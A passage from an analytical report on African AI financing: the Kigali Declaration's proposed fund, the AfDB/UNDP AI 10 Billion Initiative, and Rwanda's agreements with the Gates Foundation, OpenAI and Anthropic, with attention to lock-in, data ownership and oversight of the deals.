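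| Feature | What Velasco and colleagues recommend | What the Declaration provides for the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Independent review of proposals, and no contributor with more than 20% of the votes | No voting rules or review body |
| Predictable money | A fundraising round every three to five years, and reserves to cover 12 months of payments | A total, with no timetable or reserve |
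| Results | A small set of clear, adaptable indicators | No indicators |
| Local ownership | An investment case from each country, with its government's endorsement | Continental priorities, but no national cases |
| Safeguards | Real-time financial reports, random audits, protection for whistleblowers and conflict-of-interest rules | A general commitment to equity and inclusion |

The Declaration does better on the mix of funders. Velasco and colleagues recommend drawing on several types of donor so that no single one can impose conditions, and the Declaration's plan to combine public, private and philanthropic money would help prevent this. The plan should also appeal to Kagame, who complains about partners who set conditions.

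Some of these features would be expensive or awkward at this scale. A fund that paid out $6 billion a year would need $6 billion in reserve, more than half of what the African Development Fund raised in its record round. A donor that gave $20 billion would supply a third of the money but have at most a fifth of the votes, and might well decide to spend its money independently.

Conflict-of-interest rules would be especially important if the Council advised on spending, since Google and Microsoft sell cloud services the fund might buy. News Ghana also calls for outside audits and public disclosure of every investment, because most countries in sub-Saharan Africa score below the world average on Transparency International's corruption index.

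Velasco and colleagues call the white paper's findings hypotheses and say that nobody has systematically studied which ways of financing AI work in low-income countries. A vaccine fund also buys a product with well-known benefits, while an AI fund would buy chips that may be out of date in a few years. A summit declaration can't fairly be expected to contain audit rules, but most donors will want to see such rules before they pay, and Smart Africa has had twenty months to publish a draft.

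### Two newer plans for $10 billion

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. They aimed to raise up to $10 billion and create 40 million jobs by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). TechAfrica News (2026) reported that the money would buy shares in early projects and fund loans.

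In October the two organisations met in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). In each country they plan to study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and then bring in governments and investors. They will begin with five countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027. This plan is close to what follows from Kaberuka's argument, and the country studies resemble the national investment cases that Velasco and colleagues recommend.

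The plan is to "orchestrate" a modest $1 billion a year, or $50 million per country once there are twenty. In its statement, UNDP says the capital already exists among governments, development banks and private investors, but doesn't say how much either organisation will contribute. Some of the $10 billion may therefore be money that others would have spent anyway.

The jobs figure deserves even more caution. By October it had fallen from 40 million to 25 million, which still works out at only $400 of investment per job, little more than the price of a cheap laptop. The figure makes sense only if most of the jobs come from the wider spread of AI rather than from the initiative itself.

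UNDP doesn't mention the Kigali fund. AI 10 Billion could still prepare projects for the fund to finance, if the fund ever has money. For now the initiative is going ahead without the fund, and donors who want to support African AI can already join it through the African Development Bank.

The other plan comes from Akinwumi Adesina, who succeeded Kaberuka as president of the bank and has since left. In November 2026 he proposed a $10 billion fund for advanced AI technology in Africa, which would anchor an effort to raise $50 billion over ten years. Odoh (2026), in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*, reports his warning that Africa would depend on other countries if it failed to invest.

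Adesina's total is close to the Kigali figure, but unlike the Declaration, he separates the fund from the money it is supposed to attract and sets a ten-year period. He proposed creating a new fund instead of paying into the existing plan, so the two would probably compete for the same donors. But he no longer runs a bank that could start it, and his proposal has even less backing than the Kigali fund, which at least has 52 governments' signatures.

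## What have foreign companies and funders agreed to provide in Rwanda?

The $60 billion fund has not yet received a contribution, but foreign funders and companies have made much smaller agreements with Rwanda itself. The Gates Foundation is paying for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which spreads AI tools in health, farming and education. The foundation and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are also funding Horizon1000, a programme for primary care clinics. The AI developer Anthropic supplies software and training under a memorandum of understanding.

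Kagame's part in these agreements is small. Ingabire, his ICT minister, signed the hub agreement and usually speaks for the government about the others. On 20 July 2026, Kagame met Bill Gates, who was visiting Rwanda. According to allAfrica, Kagame's office said they had discussed working together more closely on health, farming, AI and digital public infrastructure, but did not mention new money. Six weeks earlier, Kagame had chaired the cabinet meeting that approved a National AI Agency, which will handle AI investment and governance.

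### The AI Scaling Hub

Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health, signed an MOU for the hub during the Kigali summit. Devex's *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa* valued the MOU at $7.5 million over three years. C4IR Rwanda hosts the hub, the first of four that the foundation plans in Africa.

In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, a minister of state in the ICT ministry, told senators that the funding had reached $17.5 million, according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025). The Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) lists a smaller commitment of $7,374,838 to C4IR Rwanda over 34 months. This commitment is close to the sum in the original MOU and dates from November, a month after Iradukunda's statement.

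The foundation's second record, *eFiche Limited* (2025), lists $2,213,251 over 36 months for a Kigali firm that will use AI to help primary care workers make decisions. It doesn't mention the hub. Even if the eFiche grant counts towards the $17.5 million, the two records leave about $7.9 million unexplained. The foundation may have given the rest to other organisations, or promised it without yet committing it. For now, $7.4 million is the safest figure for the hub, though this is a commitment and C4IR Rwanda may not have spent it yet.

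The New Times describes five projects. Irembo is building a telemedicine service that patients can reach by text message, phone or web, with AI that assesses their symptoms and advises them in Kinyarwanda. An ultrasound tool lets a nurse with little training make a few simple sweeps, then estimates the age of the pregnancy and flags it if it is risky, in under ten minutes. The other three projects forecast demand for medicines, advise small farmers, and mark primary school tests from photographs of the answer sheets.

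Iradukunda expected the first applications to be running in 2026. Neither the ministry nor the foundation seems to have published figures on how many people use them.

### Horizon1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000 in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), they are committing $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" to reach 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. The announcement names no Rwandan signatory and doesn't separate cash from software. The split matters because software usually costs a company much less to provide than it charges.

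The average is $50,000 a clinic, and Rwanda will get only part of the total. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the programme will later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. iAfrica, citing the Associated Press, says the Rwandan pilot covers more than 50 clinics. At the average, 50 clinics would cost $2.5 million. The eFiche grant is about that size, and its purpose seems closer to Horizon1000's than to the hub's, but neither funder has publicly linked the grant to Horizon1000.

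Rwanda came first because it has too few health workers and a government keen on technology, according to Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*. It has one health worker for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends four. (That ratio may be out of date, since Cullinan reports that Rwanda has almost reached its goal of quadrupling its health workforce.)

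The shortage can't be the whole reason, because most of the region has one. Rwanda also has good internet coverage, drones that deliver blood, and more than 60,000 community health workers who could use the tools. A funder testing whether the software works would sensibly start where a lost internet connection is least likely to ruin the test. But success in Rwanda would then be weaker evidence that the software will work in the other 950 or so clinics. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, warned at the launch that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power.

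The tools would help staff follow medical guidelines and cut their paperwork. Ingabire wants one for community health workers that improves the diagnosis of malaria, which makes up about 70% of their cases. Gates expected the programme to focus on pregnant women and people with HIV, who could get advice before reaching the clinic, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates and OpenAI launch Ksh.6B AI health initiative for Africa* (2026). He thought a typical visit could be about twice as fast and "much better quality".

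That was a forecast, and when Gates toured a health centre in Rwamagana District six months later, allAfrica still described Horizon1000 as a pilot. OpenAI had promised to learn "openly along the way", but neither it nor the foundation appears to have published any results from Rwanda by early December 2026.

### Anthropic's licences and credits

Anthropic began working in Rwanda in November 2025 through an education partnership that also involved ALX, a technology training company. According to Anthropic, the partnership included 2,000 licences for Rwandan educators to use Claude Pro, the paid version of its chatbot. Public servants were to get AI training, and students in eight African countries were to get a learning companion called Chidi.

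The three-year MOU of February 2026 extends this to health and the rest of government. Government developers get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training, and API credits (prepaid use of Claude by their own software). Anthropic will also support the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI for health*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, gives a cash sum or names the signatories. The size of the credits isn't public either. If a licence is worth about $20 a month, the 2,000 licences are worth about $480,000 a year, so the education part is probably small next to the Gates grants.

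Ingabire had said in January that Rwanda was talking to Anthropic about a health intelligence platform that would feed into national planning, but neither announcement mentions it. GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind* reports that a national AI literacy programme had reached more than 5,000 teachers by the end of 2025. It doesn't say whether Anthropic was involved.

### The data centres went elsewhere

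Kagame put compute first on his list in Geneva, but these agreements provide little of it apart from Anthropic's credits and a promise that the hub will help start-ups get computing resources. The largest plan discussed at the Kigali summit did not name Rwanda as a site. It came from Cassava Technologies, whose founder, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, co-chaired the event. According to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*, Cassava said it would install Nvidia's chips in its South African data centres by June 2025 and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

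ICTworks, a blog about technology in development, reports that the South African centre opened in March 2026, nine months late, after a $720 million investment. That is almost a hundred times the confirmed grant for Rwanda's hub. Cassava chose five of Africa's larger economies, which fits what Microsoft's president told the Davos panel about building where there is demand.

### Is this aid under another name?

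The two Gates programmes are mostly aid, since the foundation gives grants and asks for no profit. Gates presented Horizon1000 as a way to soften the effect of aid cuts, after global health aid fell by just under 27% in a year, by his foundation's estimate. He told the Davos audience that Africans should have an AI health adviser "without having to pay anything for it".

Horizon1000's funding is small compared with the aid Rwanda is losing. Britain alone plans to cut its yearly aid to Rwanda by £23 million by 2028/29, while fifty clinics would get about $2.5 million in total at Horizon1000's average per clinic. Software also cannot replace medicines or nurses' salaries. Gates argues that AI makes the remaining money and staff go further. He may be right, but Adegoke points out that nobody has tested this.

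The support in these agreements differs from ordinary aid in who provides it. The Gates Foundation signed the hub agreement only weeks after Britain and Germany had suspended aid over Congo. A private foundation doesn't have to follow any government's foreign policy, so its money makes Rwanda's income less sensitive to the war there.

Anthropic's contribution is harder to classify because it could be both a gift and a way to win customers. Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, criticized the deal in remarks to the magazine Rest of World that ICTworks quotes, saying it gets somebody else to "absorb the cost of adoption" for Anthropic.

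### What happens when the credits end?

Alayande's main complaint is that the deal promotes the use of AI without building local capacity. He told Harris (2026), in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future*, that government programmers who train on one company's tools may find it hard to stop using them.

How hard it would be to stop using Claude depends on what the programmers build. If a ministry developer uses Claude Code to write a program that schedules vaccinations, the finished program will keep running after the credits run out. But if the program sends every patient's notes to Claude for a summary, it will stop working unless the ministry starts paying or switches to another company's model. Before switching, the ministry would have to check that the new model handles notes in Kinyarwanda as well as the old one did.

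Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, fears that the second kind of software is already spreading, and asks who would be accountable if Anthropic raised its prices or withdrew a model. But Sofi wrote this only a month after the signing, and the public terms promise the health ministry only support, so calling the company a "backbone" was at least premature. Sofi also thinks Rwanda will probably benefit and is making "a calculated bet" that early deals will attract more investment. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that the deal was a positive step, partly because it gives Rwandan educators some of the latest models.

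Alayande would prefer local computing capacity and AI systems that the government controls, perhaps even a Rwandan equivalent of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That would cost far more than anything in these agreements. It would be cheaper to keep a freely downloadable model, such as one of DeepSeek's, tested and ready as a backup. No company could withdraw it, although Rwanda would still need chips to run it.

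Horizon1000's expenses will also continue after its funding ends, as ICTworks points out, and the announcement names no funder for 2029. AI may be the smaller part of those expenses. The health centre that Gates toured serves about 37,000 people. If each of them came once a year and each visit used five cents' worth of AI, the centre would owe $1,850 a year. Devices, internet access and technicians could easily cost more, and health projects tend to lose them when donors leave. Gates called the $50 million "just the beginning", but that isn't a commitment to pay for the rest.

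### Whose data, and whose experiment?

A nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a Horizon1000 tool may be sending them to the United States. According to ICTworks, OpenAI processes requests there by default and charges extra to use other regions, and the announcement doesn't specify which arrangement applies in Rwanda. ICTworks also asks who would own a model that OpenAI adapted using Rwandan records. That question will probably come up, because Ingabire wants AI in the health system to learn from Rwanda's own data.

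In May 2025 the cabinet also adopted a policy that helps public institutions share data, which Ingabire said would "fuel our AI ambitions", according to CAJ News' *Rwanda lauds Africa's progress in bridging global AI gaps* (2025). Pooled data is more valuable to both Rwandan developers and foreign companies, which makes the contracts more important. Chander supported the Anthropic deal but warned Rwanda to make sure that the company doesn't misuse its data. Rwanda's AI policy requires organisations that handle personal data to check their security regularly, but these checks don't determine who may use the data or the models trained on it.

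Kenya has shown that a country can get better terms. It signed a $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States in December 2025, and a consumer group sued over the plan to share health data. The High Court suspended the data-sharing part, and the two governments amended the agreement so that Kenyan law prevails, according to ICTworks. An appeal court has since temporarily lifted the suspension.

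Nobody outside the government and Anthropic reviewed Rwanda's MOU, and no rule required an outside review. Sofi says this is normal for such deals everywhere, and contrasts them with clinical trials, where a review board protects the patients. The new National AI Agency could review such deals in Rwanda, but its duties include speeding up investment in AI, so it would have an interest in seeing them signed.

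This matters more because Rwanda is, in Adegoke's words, a "testing ground". The eFiche grant's aims include "replicable models for global learning". Some country has to try the technology first, and Rwandans may get tools that suit their language and their diseases. Andrew Muhire, a health ministry official, has said the technology should strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it. Still, patients bear the risk if the software gives bad advice, and they deserve to see the results before other countries copy the model.

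### Participant or market?

Kagame said at the Kigali summit that Africa must be, in Ochieng's words, "an active player" in AI and not just a market (*Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa*, 2025). His prime minister, Nsengiyumva, drew the same distinction in September 2026 in the three questions that Whitehead reported. He had already argued that Africa can't build financial sovereignty on payment "rails it does not control", according to KT Press.

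The critics' objections suggest two practical ways to draw the line, neither of which comes from the prime minister. One is to ask who makes the tools, and the other is to ask what Rwanda would keep if the provider left.

| Agreement | Who makes the tools | What Rwanda would keep |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scaling Hub | Partly Rwandan organisations, such as Irembo | Local software and the people who maintain it, if they find new funding |
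| Horizon1000 | OpenAI supplies the technology; the role of Rwandan firms is unclear | Trained health workers; the rights to adapted models are undisclosed |
| Anthropic MOU | Government developers, using Anthropic's models | Their skills and the code they write, but not the models or the credits |
| Cassava and Nvidia | Cassava, in other countries | Nothing, as Rwanda has no agreement with them |

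The hub comes closest to making Rwanda a participant. Some of its projects, such as forecasting demand for medicines, don't need a large language model like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Rwanda is a customer in the Anthropic deal, but it may become a participant if its developers learn enough to build without the company. Mutale Nkonde of the Oxford Internet Institute, who is otherwise critical of the deal, told Harris it could be "really positive" if it trained Rwanda's best technical talent.

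Rwanda might get better terms if it negotiated jointly with other countries. ICTworks proposes that twenty countries buy AI services together and put the same rules on data, audits and ending the agreement into every contract. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute explains that African governments don't do this because it is hard to coordinate and each can get a deal faster alone. Kagame is unusually well placed to try, since he chairs Smart Africa's board, but so far his government has signed on its own with Anthropic and the Gates Foundation.
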